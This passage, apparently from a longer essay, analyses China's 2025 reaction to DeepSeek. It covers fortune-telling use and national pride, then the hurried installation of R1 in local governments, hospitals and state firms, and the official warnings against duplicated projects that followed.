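People soon began using the chatbot to tell their fortunes. They typed in their *bazi*, the eight characters that a diviner derives from the year, month, day and hour of birth, and asked what lay ahead. Afra calls this the chatbot's most popular use on Chinese social media, but gives no figures. People also used it for many ordinary tasks. In mid-February, *Tsinghua users' guide on DeepSeek goes viral* (Zou, 2025) listed tutorials on wedding invitations, Photoshop and mathematics as well as fortune-telling. One tutorial that promised to teach DeepSeek in a minute had received more than 11,000 likes in ten days.

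Afra's claim that users seeking their personal fortunes also saw the nation's destiny shifting has little support in the best data on the fortune-telling. *Divination by Prompt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 232 posts and 23,340 comments from the social platform Xiaohongshu, up to 10 April 2025, and on interviews with 26 users and six professional diviners. The researchers searched for "DeepSeek" together with *xuanxue*, a word for mystical practices. Users prefer this word because platforms often flag "fortune-telling" as superstition. The researchers used a later DeepSeek model to sort the comments by topic, after checking its results against those of human coders on a sample of 224.

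General readings of a person's fate were the largest category, with 6,307 comments. Love and marriage had 3,411, and jobs, study and exams had 3,195. Another 1,470 asked when to try for a rare prize in a computer game. People also asked about lottery numbers, lost earphones and dead pets. None of the eleven categories was about the country. The search terms would have missed some patriotic posts, and Xiaohongshu's users are mostly young women, so the study cannot rule out that others asked DeepSeek about China. But these users were mainly worried about their own lives. Some interviewees had started out of curiosity, because posts about it were everywhere and it was free, and others because they were anxious about an exam or a relationship.

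People who used DeepSeek for fortune-telling also treated it as software that needed good instructions. They typically told it that it was a top-tier *bazi* master and must strictly follow the theory, and other users then reported whether the same wording had worked for them. Professional diviners joined the discussion to say that DeepSeek was hopeless and that they had met a capable human master.

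DeepSeek's success also came during a run of good news. In January, Americans who feared a ban on TikTok, the video app with a Chinese parent company, moved in large numbers to Xiaohongshu, where Chinese users could talk to them directly. Robots made by Unitree performed at the Spring Festival Gala, the New Year's Eve television show. *Nezha 2* overtook Pixar's *Inside Out 2* as the highest-grossing animated film ever made. Deep News' *Zhihu Releases 2025 Top Ten Questions* (2025) reports that it was also the first Chinese film to take ten billion yuan, and that the question-and-answer site Zhihu included both the film and R1 in its list of the year's ten leading questions. Afra writes that patriotic ticket-buying helped the film, and she counts even a new marriage law and a more varied Gala among the signs people saw of national fortune. Because so many unrelated events can count as signs,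 *guoyun* is better understood as a name for a good mood than as a claim about DeepSeek.

### Explanations of the pride

Afra connects the mood with the pandemic. She did not see her parents for two years, and a cousin had a breakdown after three months locked in his university dormitory. Many people then wanted to *run*, a Chinese word that sounds like the English one and had become slang for emigrating. She argues that people who had been through this wanted reassurance, and that national destiny offered them a "therapeutic" story in which present troubles lead to triumph. Her argument rests on her own experience and that of people close to her.

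The economy may be a simpler explanation. The New York Times described the news as "a shot in the arm" for a discouraged technology industry and a public living with stagnation, and those problems persisted in January 2025, two years after the lockdowns ended. Neither explanation accounts for why the good news had to be about technology and the United States. Readers had greeted Huawei's phone in much the same way in 2023, which suggests that the American chip controls mattered at least as much as any domestic cause. "Not only it was a failure, they also hurt themselves," one Weibo user wrote of the controls, in a post that Bloomberg translated.

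Many Chinese also saw DeepSeek as an answer to the charge that China only copies. Suspicions that DeepSeek had taken technology from OpenAI revived that charge almost at once. On 29 January Hu Xijin asked DeepSeek's chatbot to respond honestly to them. According to the Asia Business Daily's *It Feels Like Being Accused of 'Copying Homework'*, the chatbot compared the suspicion to being accused by a classmate after spending a night solving the problems oneself, and added that everybody in AI stands on the shoulders of giants. (The fake Liang had also mentioned the shoulders of giants, but the image is far too common to show that a chatbot wrote his reply.) A chatbot's answer is not evidence of how the company trained it, but this one expressed a resentment that many Chinese recognised.

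Some Chinese commentators half accepted the charge. In *What Insights Does DeepSeek Offer for China's Economy?*, a column for the business magazine Caixin, Chen (2025) hoped that the breakthrough would encourage companies to do basic research instead of remaining technology followers for ever. This implies that they had been followers until then. The pride was often relief, which carried the same admission about the past.

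Engineers had their own version of this feeling. Afra quotes the technology writer Kevin Xu, who describes Chinese programmers' "zeal" for open-source software, meaning code that anyone may use and change. Xu says they are thrilled when a foreign company, especially one in Silicon Valley, adopts their work, and will fix bugs for it at all hours without pay. "It's all for the validation and approval," he writes. They know that many foreigners think everything in China is stolen, and that Chinese firms have used a great deal of free foreign code, so they want to make something good enough for foreigners to use in return. Xu thinks this explains DeepSeek's openness better than politics or a bet against Nvidia's shares does. Liang's remark that for technical people "being followed is a real sense of achievement" supports this view.

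A more political current is the "Industrial Party" (*gongyedang*), a loose group of engineers, programmers and other patriots who believe that technology decides the fate of nations. Its best-known story is *Illumine Linga*, an online novel by many authors in which modern engineers travel back to the last years of the Ming dynasty with industrial equipment, build factories on Hainan and in Guangdong, and set out to dominate the world. DeepSeek would naturally have appealed to such readers. But Afra admits that some Chinese readers find the novel embarrassingly nationalistic, and that much of the country's technology community has never heard of it or views it with scepticism. The Industrial Party can explain some of the loudest enthusiasm for DeepSeek, but not its appeal to people such as the Xiaohongshu user who wanted her horoscope.

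Academic work puts more weight on history. Zhang and Lbova's article on DeepSeek and Chinese technological nationalism, *DeepSeek (AI) в рамках концепта китайского технологического национализма XXI в*, attributes the pride to public recognition of companies as engines of national progress, to success in global competition, and to resentment at China's past backwardness. Its evidence is official documents and scholarly writing, which show the ideas available to the public but not how many people held them. Zhang and Lbova also note that one school of Chinese scholars wants technological autonomy, while another thinks open markets and foreign cooperation are better for innovation.

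Novelty also contributed to the excitement. Mainland users could not easily reach the leading foreign chatbots, and Bloomberg noted that DeepSeek was the first AI this capable that many of them had used. Some called it a therapist or a close friend. ChatGPT had astonished Americans just as much in late 2022, and part of what looked from abroad like patriotic fervour was probably the same surprise two years later.

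### How deep and wide the mood was

Counts of posts suggest a favourable but not unanimous reception. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Public attitudes toward DeepSeek on Chinese social media*, collected 86,008 Weibo posts and kept 59,679 after removing unusable ones. A language model they trained to judge tone rated 46.3 per cent of these positive, 39.6 per cent neutral and 14.0 per cent negative. A summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI gives the model's accuracy as 82 per cent on posts that people had labelled by hand, so it misjudged nearly one in five. A positive post may also praise a well-written essay rather than China. Still, fewer than half of the posts were positive, even though deletions and social pressure favour praise.

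Their other results suggest that the conversation about DeepSeek reflected both national feeling and interest in the product. Discussion peaked on 27 January, when DeepSeek led the app charts, and again, nearly as high, on 19 March, when Weibo built the model into its own search assistant. The March peak was not linked to a panic in the American stock market. But posts about DeepSeek dwelt on self-reliance and rivalry with the United States, whereas earlier research on ChatGPT had found people discussing education, writing and privacy.

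*Cross-Platform Short-Video Diplomacy* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) analysed 211,090 Chinese comments on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, under videos about relations with the United States. About 46 per cent were negative towards America and 11 per cent positive. Data collection ended in September 2024, so the hostility that made "Americans are anxious" a popular hashtag existed before R1. *Affective counterpublics under constraint* (Bei Zhang, 2025) studied 20,037 Weibo posts about AI ethics from August 2023 to January 2025. Institutions promoted compliance with the rules, while ordinary users expressed a range of emotions and were particularly fond of satire. These users did more than repeat official messages, although Zhang's data stop within days of R1's release.

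None of these researchers surveyed a representative sample of Chinese people. ThePrint also reported that Chinese posts rarely acknowledged DeepSeek's censorship and that platforms limited discussion of its faults, so any count of opinions would underrepresent this kind of criticism. Doubts about the technology were easier to publish. On 24 February, Xinmin Weekly described an experiment in which DeepSeek, told to act as a journalist, generated a question for Liang about whether his low costs came from chips his hedge fund had hoarded early rather than from better algorithms. The magazine thought this question covered most of the controversy and concluded that, for the moment, R1 proved only that Liang could build a model about as good as OpenAI's latest.

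People in the industry kept using the language of destiny after the holiday. Xinmin Weekly (2026) quoted practitioners who felt that DeepSeek's *guoyun*-level effect on every industry was "still underestimated". In December 2025 an annual survey of the Chinese language chose "DeepSeek" as its domestic word of the year. Both show that the company remained famous, but they are weaker evidence about whether the wider public felt more hopeful.

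A reader living in China raised this doubt in a comment on Afra's essay. They had seen very little increase in optimism and wondered how far the change of mood reached beyond technology circles. They found more truth in an interview with the scholar Xu Jilin, who thinks that young Chinese have lost interest in grand theories and care about the practical side of daily life. The reader added that slower growth had probably lowered young people's expectations. They conceded that this was one person's impression of an enormous country, but it fits the Xiaohongshu data, in which young people asked DeepSeek about jobs, exams and former boyfriends. The pride of January 2025 probably reached many people but changed little about how most of them saw their own prospects.

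## February to August 2025: the rush to install DeepSeek in government, hospitals and companies

Some Chinese offices began installing R1 almost as soon as they reopened after the New Year holiday in the first week of February 2025. Early that month, Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, connected the model to its government network for more than 20,000 civil servants. According to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025), this made Shenzhen the first Chinese city to announce that its government was using DeepSeek. A hospital in Guangzhou followed on 10 February. *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025) cites a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding of 72 provincial and city governments that had "fully deployed" the model by early March.

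### Free weights and ready-made machines

State bodies had previously been slow to go digital. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) cites a 2022 survey in which only 4.5 per cent of executives at state-owned companies thought their firm's digital transformation was meeting expectations. The consultancy's explanation for the sudden change is that the best language models had until then been foreign or closed, which made them risky or expensive for the state to use. R1 was Chinese and free, and an office could run it without sending documents to an outside company. The 2023 rules on generative AI were little obstacle because they exempt in-house use.

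This explanation is right but incomplete. Alibaba had been publishing capable open-weight models, called Qwen, well before R1, and they had not set off a similar rush. R1 was better at reasoning, but it was also the first Chinese model that most officials had heard of.

Running a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so institutions could also use Chinese chips. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* describes how leading hospitals set up their systems. The General Hospital of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) ran R1 on Huawei's Ascend processors, which compete with Nvidia's, and required all data to stay inside the hospital. Peking Union Medical College Hospital installed the full 671-billion-parameter version on its own premises. DeepSeek had trained its models on American chips, but a hospital that ran one on Ascend could fairly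 call its system Chinese in both hardware and software.

Many buyers had no engineers who could install DeepSeek, so manufacturers sold them an "all-in-one machine", a server with the model already installed. *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, translates an article about these machines by Erica Zhao of the technology outlet Leiphone. The biggest sellers, including H3C and a subsidiary of Inspur, were established suppliers with good connections to state companies and banks. Ding adds that Chinese customers are unused to paying for software, so a physical box is easier to sell than a subscription. Other customers could use DeepSeek through the cloud services of Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which all offered it although each had its own models to promote.

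### Local governments and their "AI civil servants"

On 18 February Futian, another district of Shenzhen, introduced 70 "AI employees", which were DeepSeek-based assistants connected to stores of local documents. They covered 240 administrative tasks, from document processing to emergency management and attracting investment. Shenzhen Daily reported that they formatted documents correctly 95 per cent of the time and cut review time by 90 per cent. Accuracy in handling requests from the public supposedly rose from 70 to 95 per cent. The newspaper did not explain who had measured any of this, or how.

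Meizhou, a city in the same province, published more exact figures for its public hotline. The average wait had fallen from 32 seconds to 23, and the time needed to resolve a call from 254 seconds to 194. But the city connected DeepSeek to the hotline on Friday 21 February, and Global Times' *Local governments, hospitals in China embrace DeepSeek* (2025) reported the results two days later. Unless Meizhou had already been testing the system, the new figures cover only a day or two of calls.

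Wuxi put a DeepSeek assistant into local apps to help community workers with mediation and domestic violence cases. Guiyang used DeepSeek to answer questions about the city administration and help dispatch emergency services, and an official claimed that it could save lives by recommending first aid. Linyi, in Shandong province, added it to a government system that draws up credit profiles of businesses. That system had helped companies obtain 3.66 billion yuan (about $510 million) in loans, but Shenzhen Daily's report does not separate out DeepSeek's contribution. On 4 March Beijing's city government launched a round-the-clock DeepSeek adviser for people registering a company, and promoted it as an "AI civil servant". Thome noted at the end of March that the central government had not said whether it would use DeepSeek itself.

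The best evidence of what local officials wanted is a list that Xiamen, a port city in the south-east, published on 18 March. *Notice of the Xiamen City Data Administration*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, contains 110 possible uses of AI proposed by 16 city and 18 district departments. It gives contact details for each so that companies could make an offer. Most of the proposals are harmless, such as catching errors in paperwork or helping teachers grade assignments. Several, mainly from the districts, concern predictive policing or surveillance, including the "Sharp Eyes" camera network. Only a few recommend DeepSeek by name. Thome had found no evidence that the authorities were using DeepSeek for surveillance, and the Xiamen list provides none, but it shows that some districts wanted to use large models for this.

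Shenzhen's government seems to have expected some unease. It assured residents that it had tested the model rigorously and that a professional team would still be available at all hours. Thome takes this as a sign that people remained suspicious of AI. Some civil servants were pleased. Global Times quoted a civil servant from Hebei, surnamed Tian, who liked that DeepSeek kept colloquial expressions out of official documents and left her more time for policy. Wu Shenkuo of the Internet Society of China warned in Shenzhen Daily that governments could become too dependent on the technology and that its use in their decisions raised questions of fairness.

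Criticism from the public was mostly indirect. A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Taipei Times (2025), described hashtags that mocked chatbots' errors and "a mountain of AI public relations stunts". She argued that the more Xi Jinping endorsed AI, the less likely people were to question it openly. She also noted that China has the world's highest share of people who think AI tools bring more benefits than drawbacks, so many who laughed at the mistakes may well have approved of the technology. This evidence doesn't show what people in Futian or Beijing thought of the service they received.

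### Companies and the army

State-owned companies moved as quickly as the cities. The chemicals group Sinochem announced its use of DeepSeek on 13 February. By the end of the month, more than 20 large companies controlled by the central government had done the same, according to an Economic Information Daily count cited by Global Times. Li (2025) reports in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models* that the oil companies Sinopec, PetroChina and CNOOC had built DeepSeek into their own language models. Some big state firms already had experience with AI models. PipeChina, which runs the national pipelines, had launched its own with Huawei's cloud division in December 2024 and was already using it for more than 20 purposes, Asia Times reported.

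Private firms also wanted to show that they were using DeepSeek. The carmaker BYD added it to the driver-assistance system in some of its cars, and a software company in Zhuhai used it to speed up the approval of property contracts. Three weeks after R1's release, the port of Ningbo-Zhoushan said that the model was helping it to recognise cargo, vehicles and customs seals. R1 processes only text, so a different system must have processed the images. DeepSeek may have helped to handle the results, but organisations evidently meant many different things by "using DeepSeek". Pupils at a middle school in Shenzhen also used learning software based on DeepSeek, and a hospital of Shenzhen University was building a system for both its research and its patients.

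There is less evidence about the armed forces, and most of it concerns hopes rather than actual use. Defense One's *To China, DeepSeek is more than an app* quotes Xu Bingjun, a researcher at two Beijing think tanks, who called DeepSeek a "paradigm shift in military AI". He expected it to speed up commanders' decisions and support unmanned weapons and network defence. He also thought it needed so little computing power that the military could train systems on ordinary consumer hardware. Other Chinese analysts wanted to use it in war games. The article, written by Americans, suggests that these hopes are overstated, because DeepSeek still trailed its competitors and China might not have enough chips. ChinAI mentions reports that the Chinese military was an early user, but treats them with the same caution as other announcements. The PLA hospital's use of DeepSeek is well documented, but it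 was for medicine, not combat.

### DeepSeek in the hospitals

The reported number of hospitals using DeepSeek rose quickly, although the counts do not all measure the same thing. About 90 leading hospitals were using it by 25 February. In early March, Caixin Global (2025) reported that over 100 top-tier public hospitals were experimenting with it, while The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025) reported that at least 300 hospitals were using it. The Wire China cites a count of more than 755 hospitals and clinics by May.

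The most careful study of these installations is *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in 2025. In May and again in late June, they searched the official websites and WeChat accounts of the top 100 hospitals in a 2023 national ranking for announcements about DeepSeek. They excluded general articles about the model and plans not yet carried out. One researcher coded each announcement's description of the system's purpose, testing and risks, and another checked every decision. They found 58 DeepSeek systems in 48 of the 100 hospitals. The first was at the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, and 37 of the 58 were in place within a month of it.

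Hospitals intended 35 of the 58 systems to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatment or medicines. Half were for writing clinical documents, and nearly half were for arranging appointments. Only 21 of the 58 announcements clearly mentioned an assessment before the system went into service. Thirteen gave a result, but none explained the cases or method behind it. Only five mentioned any risks, and all five included hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. One hospital stated that the doctor remained ultimately responsible.

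Jiang and colleagues also compared the hospitals' claims with 27 published studies that tested DeepSeek on clinical cases. The hospitals reported diagnostic accuracy of 90 to 100 per cent. Studies that checked the model's diagnoses against known correct answers found 62 to 89 per cent. The researchers conclude that hospitals tend to overstate performance and understate risk. The comparison doesn't establish this, because none of the studies tested a system installed at one of these hospitals, and the typical study used only about 21 cases. Some hospitals may also have run tests that they never published. But the first hospital to install R1 did so three weeks after its release, a period that included the New Year holiday, so it is unlikely to have assessed the model thoroughly.

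In April 2025 a group of doctors that included Wong Tien Yin, the founding head of Tsinghua University's medical schools, asked in a viewpoint in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". According to The Star, their first concern was that the model made fluently written mistakes. Busy doctors might accept them, while careful doctors would have to spend scarce time checking the output. Local installation was another problem. It keeps patients' records inside the hospital, but it also makes the hospital responsible for protecting them, and many hospitals lack the staff and systems for that. The group also worried about patients outside the hospital, who could now get medical advice on their phones with no doctor to correct it. Taipei Times quotes them as saying that some patients brought in treatment plans from DeepSeek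 and insisted that their doctors follow them.

Supporters of the rollout could cite the 40-fold gain in the efficiency of patient follow-up that Chen and Miao (2025) reported in *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals*. A hospital in Xuzhou made a similar claim, telling The Wire China that robots calling patients did in ten minutes what had taken its staff seven hours, so both figures may come from the same source. Faster calls are an improvement only if they identify patients who are getting worse.

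A better reply is that many Chinese patients have no good doctor to consult. The Wire China cites a 2020 study which found that as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a common heart condition. In another study, in the small city of Luohe, Baidu's chatbot diagnosed angina and asthma correctly 77 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for local physicians. The chatbot also ordered unnecessary tests and prescribed inappropriate medicines at alarming rates, as Chinese physicians often do. This is a strong argument for trying AI in poor areas, but it does little to justify what happened in early 2025, when many of the country's best hospitals, which have plenty of specialists, installed a model that hardly anybody had tested on patients.

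Wong told The Wire China that an ageing country with too few doctors has to have medical AI, but that serious accidents could make people lose trust and delay it by years, perhaps a decade. Regulators allow AI to support doctors but not to replace them, which gives limited protection if doctors stop checking its output. Jiang and colleagues add that the 2023 regulations put most of the duties on the companies that supply a model and few on the hospitals that use it. Nobody had yet measured whether patients did better or worse with these systems.

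### What people actually used

ChinAI is sceptical about how much people used the installed models. When Zhao asked suppliers of all-in-one machines about repeat customers, only one leading supplier could name any, a research institute that had bought two machines. From April, inquiries fell from hundreds a day to little more than ten. Suppliers often announced that they had adapted DeepSeek for a customer as soon as they had a deal, before doing the work. Some remembered demonstrating their machines to hospital managers who had no questions at the end. In large hospitals the machines could not always serve enough people at once, and small hospitals often had computer systems too old to connect to them.

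Surveys of medical staff support some of this. Liu, Xie and colleagues questioned 571 medical professionals at 102 institutions for *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (2026). About 43 per cent said their institution had installed DeepSeek, with a higher share in the rich east than in the west. But 80 per cent had never used it for clinical documents, one of the uses hospitals announced most often.

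Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The “DeepSeek effect” and the adoption–integration gap of generative artificial intelligence*, found much wider use among intensive-care doctors who also teach and do research. In December 2024, 64.7 per cent of a group of 456 were using some kind of generative AI. A year later, 94.1 per cent of a second group of 372 were, and a third of these users did so every day. The share with any formal training stayed at about 13 per cent. The size of the increase is uncertain because only a quarter of the second group said they had used such tools before January 2025, far below the first group's 64.7 per cent. Either the groups differed or people remembered badly. Both surveys, like the one by Liu and colleagues, also relied on volunteers recruited online or through professional networks, who are probably keener on technology than most.

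The two surveys are compatible, because a doctor can ignore the hospital's official system and still consult a chatbot on a phone. Zhou and colleagues asked the users in their second group to rank their reasons for using AI more. Half put the improved quality of Chinese models first, and nearly a third put easier access first. Only two of 350 chose their institution's policy or equipment. Other Chinese models also benefited from DeepSeek's success, since 63 per cent of the users relied mainly on them and 34 per cent on DeepSeek and related tools. Individual doctors seem to have adopted AI because they found it useful, with little help from the installations that hospitals had announced.

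### Why institutions were in such a hurry

Orders from Beijing cannot explain how the rush began, because Longgang, the Guangzhou hospital and Sinochem had all acted before Xi met the heads of private companies on 17 February. Two days later, the agency that supervises central state firms convened them to discuss AI, according to Asia Times. In his Government Work Report in March, the premier called for the "extensive application" of large models. These signals probably helped the trend spread and made it harder to resist.

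Officials already knew that the government wanted wider use of AI. It had been encouraging state companies to use AI since 2023, and Sinolytics' *Chinese AI* (2025) attributes these companies' lead in language models to that support and to their strong finances. In 2024 the National Health Commission had published a list of more than 80 uses of AI in medicine. Local leaders chose DeepSeek in February 2025, weeks after the evening news had shown its founder with the premier.

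Career incentives are a likely reason for the rush. Chinese officials depend on their superiors for promotion, and installing a famous Chinese model was a cheap and visible way to show that a district was modern and loyal. The suppliers Zhao interviewed said that state firms and local governments mainly wanted to show they had adopted the model. According to the suppliers, these buyers had not worked out whether they needed the full model or a distilled one, which is a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate it. Although suppliers with falling sales have a reason to blame their customers, this complaint is specific, and an office with a task in mind would have asked which version suited it.

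It is hard to separate patriotic display from ambition, since the same announcement serves both. Still, a city that only wanted to save on paperwork had no need to advertise which model it used, and Nanchang put the company's name in its slogan, "Deepseek+Government affairs". Hospitals also faced outside pressure. According to the *JAMA* article, social media had made them afraid of looking "technologically backward", a point Jiang and colleagues repeat. Technology suppliers encouraged the leading hospitals too. A medical industry consultant told The Wire China that these hospitals do not usually pay for AI services, so companies provide them free and then use the hospitals' famous names to sell to smaller ones.

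The savings were probably real in some places. Language models are good at checking the format of a document or sorting complaints by department, and Tian's account of her office is believable. But nearly all the figures come from the governments and hospitals that had chosen the system, and they appeared within weeks. They cannot show whether DeepSeek was worth the money, and few institutions waited to find out before installing it.

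### The AI+ plan

In late August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a detailed plan for spreading AI through the economy and society. The plan added detail to the AI+ initiative, which officials had begun before DeepSeek became famous and for which DeepSeek gave them a convenient tool. Foreign Minister Wang Yi had promoted AI+ at the United Nations in September 2024, and *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (Singer, 2025) dates its domestic launch to a party economic conference that December.

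The plan covers six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its best-known target is for the uptake of applications such as smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and reach 90 per cent by 2030. These percentages do not refer to a share of economic output. If officials count machines that nobody uses, local governments could reach the target in the same way they adopted DeepSeek in the spring.

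In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Singer doubts that the plan will work. He says Beijing is repeating its method from the internet boom of the 2010s, when it announced what it wanted, local governments and private investors supplied the money, and enough of the many projects succeeded. But payment and food-delivery apps already worked when investors paid to expand them, whereas a hospital needs months or years of development before AI fits its procedures. Money was also much scarcer in 2025. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups fell to $4.7 billion in the second quarter, the lowest in a decade, and many local governments were in debt. Singer adds that competition between local governments could be very wasteful, a danger that leaders in Beijing were also beginning to discuss. The plan asks for assessments of the risk to employment.

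His comparison with the internet boom is convincing for hospitals but less so for offices, where a chatbot can be useful on the first day. Singer himself warns Americans against underestimating a country that surprised them in energy, 5G and industrial robots. Other agencies also promoted the use of AI. Shortly before the plan came out, the agency that supervises central state firms published a first list of 40 "high-value" uses of AI, which Economic Daily's *From “Bonsai-Style” Pilots to “Rainforest-Scale” Applications* (2025) presented as the end of small experiments. Later in the year, health authorities called for AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030, including the rural clinics where good doctors are hardest to find.

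## 2025: warnings against excess and tighter control of DeepSeek

### A scholar of nationalism objects

In February 2025, while offices and hospitals were hurrying to install R1, Zheng Yongnian, a prominent adviser to the Chinese government, warned that DeepSeek had "naturally spawned a wave of strong nationalist sentiment" and that "excessive nationalism would be detrimental" in the fiercer competition to come. Zheng, a political scientist whose subjects include nationalism, is dean of public policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, and he published the warning on one of the university's social media accounts. The Korea Times' *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over* reprints a South China Morning Post account of his argument.

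Zheng thought DeepSeek deserved the praise but had not changed America's overall lead. China still could not make advanced chips, which matter for everything from manufacturing to defence. It also had worse data. He argued that American companies could draw on data from the whole world, while the "limited openness of the internet" isolated China's data, and Chinese companies, government departments and regions found it hard to combine theirs. This was a criticism of censorship, made on the grounds that it held back Chinese developers.

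His main remedy was for China to relax its rules moderately, without deregulating as far as the United States, because overregulation was driving AI talent abroad. Companies had to put generative AI products through security tests by the Cyberspace Administration before offering them to the public. A draft of a general AI law had gone to the national legislature in 2024 but stalled because people in industry and the universities disagreed about it, according to legal experts involved.

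Zheng also wanted a national policy of open-source AI. Many Chinese companies had started from free Western software and then closed their own products, and he expected them to fall behind as a result. Robin Li of Baidu had taken the opposite view, calling open source "a kind of IQ tax", according to a ChinaTalk essay from early that year. Official opinion was closer to Zheng's, as state media had shown by praising DeepSeek's openness.

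Zheng worried that pride would lead China to misjudge its competitive position. His warning shows that a well-placed scholar could publicly call the mood excessive a few weeks after the holiday, at least if he was offering advice on how to catch up with the United States. It does not show that critics of nationalism also wanted more caution about AI, since Zheng wanted fewer restrictions on it.

His colleague Huang Ping used even stronger language. In Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang urges China to resist "technological nationalism" and the pursuit of full autonomy in AI. He thinks China is best at turning technology into products, which requires open markets. He wants the government to create demand through its own companies and departments instead of spending disproportionately on basic research. Huang and Liang Wenfeng, who had complained that China did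 too little original work, disagreed about what the country needed, but neither wanted it to shut itself off. Huang also praised the "entrepreneurial spirit" of local governments, which Xi Jinping viewed less favorably that summer.

### Too many provinces with the same idea

Local governments were trying to build AI industries as well as installing DeepSeek in their offices. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) quotes a March magazine article as saying that "no locality wants to miss the opportunity". The party secretary of Guangxi, a southern region of little importance to Chinese AI, said the region "cannot be absent". Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned against this at the Two Sessions, the annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body. He saw no need for every province and city to pursue the same projects, and predicted overcapacity and bad debts.

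In mid-July Xi made the same criticism at a conference on cities. He complained that when officials proposed new projects, it was "always the same few things: artificial intelligence, computing power, new-energy vehicles". He asked whether every province in the country should be developing these industries. People's Daily put the remarks on its front page on 17 July. *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today, calls such blunt, colloquial criticism unusual, because state media normally publish Xi's more formal comments.

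Xi's question in July continued an older campaign against overcapacity, so it is weak evidence that he thought the country had become too excited about DeepSeek. He was worried about waste. Factories were producing more than Chinese consumers would buy, and companies were cutting prices to survive. Carmakers were using less than half of their electric-vehicle capacity. Nominal growth, which includes price changes, was 3.9 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest outside the pandemic since quarterly records began in 1993. In March 2024, ten months before R1, Xi had already told local governments to avoid "industry bubbles".

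Other officials repeated the message in milder terms. A People's Daily commentary of 4 August urged localities to use their own strengths and follow different paths, and cited Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, as a model. The party magazine Qiushi (2026) printed Xi's speech the following January, including his advice that cities should "avoid homogeneous competition".

On 29 August, days after the State Council published its AI+ plan, Zhang Kailin of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to "resolutely avoid disorderly competition" among Chinese provinces. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January had been about rivalry between countries. Fortune reported that the agency did not specify which part of the industry needed restraint. At the same briefing, the agency promised more support for private "dark horses", probably meaning companies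 like DeepSeek. Shares in the chip designer Cambricon fell by up to 11 per cent that day, after the company warned that their price had doubled in a month.

These officials wanted fewer duplicate projects, not less AI in China as a whole. An official in a poor province could reasonably conclude that he should install AI bought from elsewhere instead of trying to build an AI industry. Even this limited advice was hard to enforce. Fu noted in November that new language models with few commercial uses were still appearing.

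### Rules for models in government offices

On 10 October, the planners and the internet regulator directly addressed the installation rush in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The two agencies told government departments to guard against "digital formalism", where formalism is the party's term for work that officials do for show. The examples include chasing technological leadership for its own sake, building duplicate systems, neglecting systems after they are built, and forcing staff to use them. Suppliers of DeepSeek machines had described much the same behaviour that spring.

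The most important change was that counties and lower levels of government should "in principle" use the computing power and models provided by the level above and not build their own. Provinces may set these up centrally and share them with the governments below. Urban districts such as Longgang and Futian, which had led the rush in Shenzhen, have the same rank as counties, so the agencies were discouraging the kind of separate local effort that newspapers had admired in February. However, the text is only a "basic reference", and "in principle" allows exceptions.

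For common tasks such as answering questions and drafting documents, departments should choose tested commercial models that have registered with the regulator. The model should play a "supportive" role. Users should see a prominent warning about its limitations, and departments that serve the public should check its output by having staff review it or by comparing answers from several models. The agencies mention hallucinations and want to protect the government's credibility. They also worry about leaked state secrets, attacks on the models and unsuitable content. Fear of waste and embarrassment and a desire for political control all contributed to these rules, which treat the model as an unreliable office tool, not as a technology that might escape human control.

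Much of the text still encourages departments to use more AI. It lists thirteen uses, which range from filling in forms to predicting market risks and include analysing drone and camera footage to detect "anomalous behavior". CSET describes the guidelines as promoting AI, including for surveillance, while warning agencies not to adopt it "willy-nilly". The state newspaper China Daily (2025) also accurately presented them as a way to "direct and expand" the use of AI in government. The guidelines do not recommend any particular model, not even DeepSeek, whose name government offices had advertised.

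### Experts who doubted language models

Some Chinese scientists thought the technology itself was overrated. Mei Hong, a professor at Peking University and former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people generalised from isolated successes without regard to context and so promised too much. Fu quotes the remark from a text dated 11 December, which must be from 2024 or earlier, so Mei was criticising the excitement about language models in general, before R1 added to it.

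In April 2025, after R1's release, Zhu Songchun, the dean of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, described the field as "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". He argued that public attention to large models had pushed fundamental research aside. Zhu directs a state-backed programme to develop artificial general intelligence, so he was not against ambitious AI, and his own research would benefit if attention and money moved away from large models. Like Zheng, he worried that China might put its effort into the wrong things and fall behind.

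Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration, had less to gain from the criticism. Sun said the same month that large models were overhyped and that a "significant gap" remained before they could serve as production tools. By then dozens of governments and many of the country's best hospitals had announced that they were using DeepSeek that way. Sun's remark suggests that part of the central government was already more doubtful than the local officials who were installing the model.

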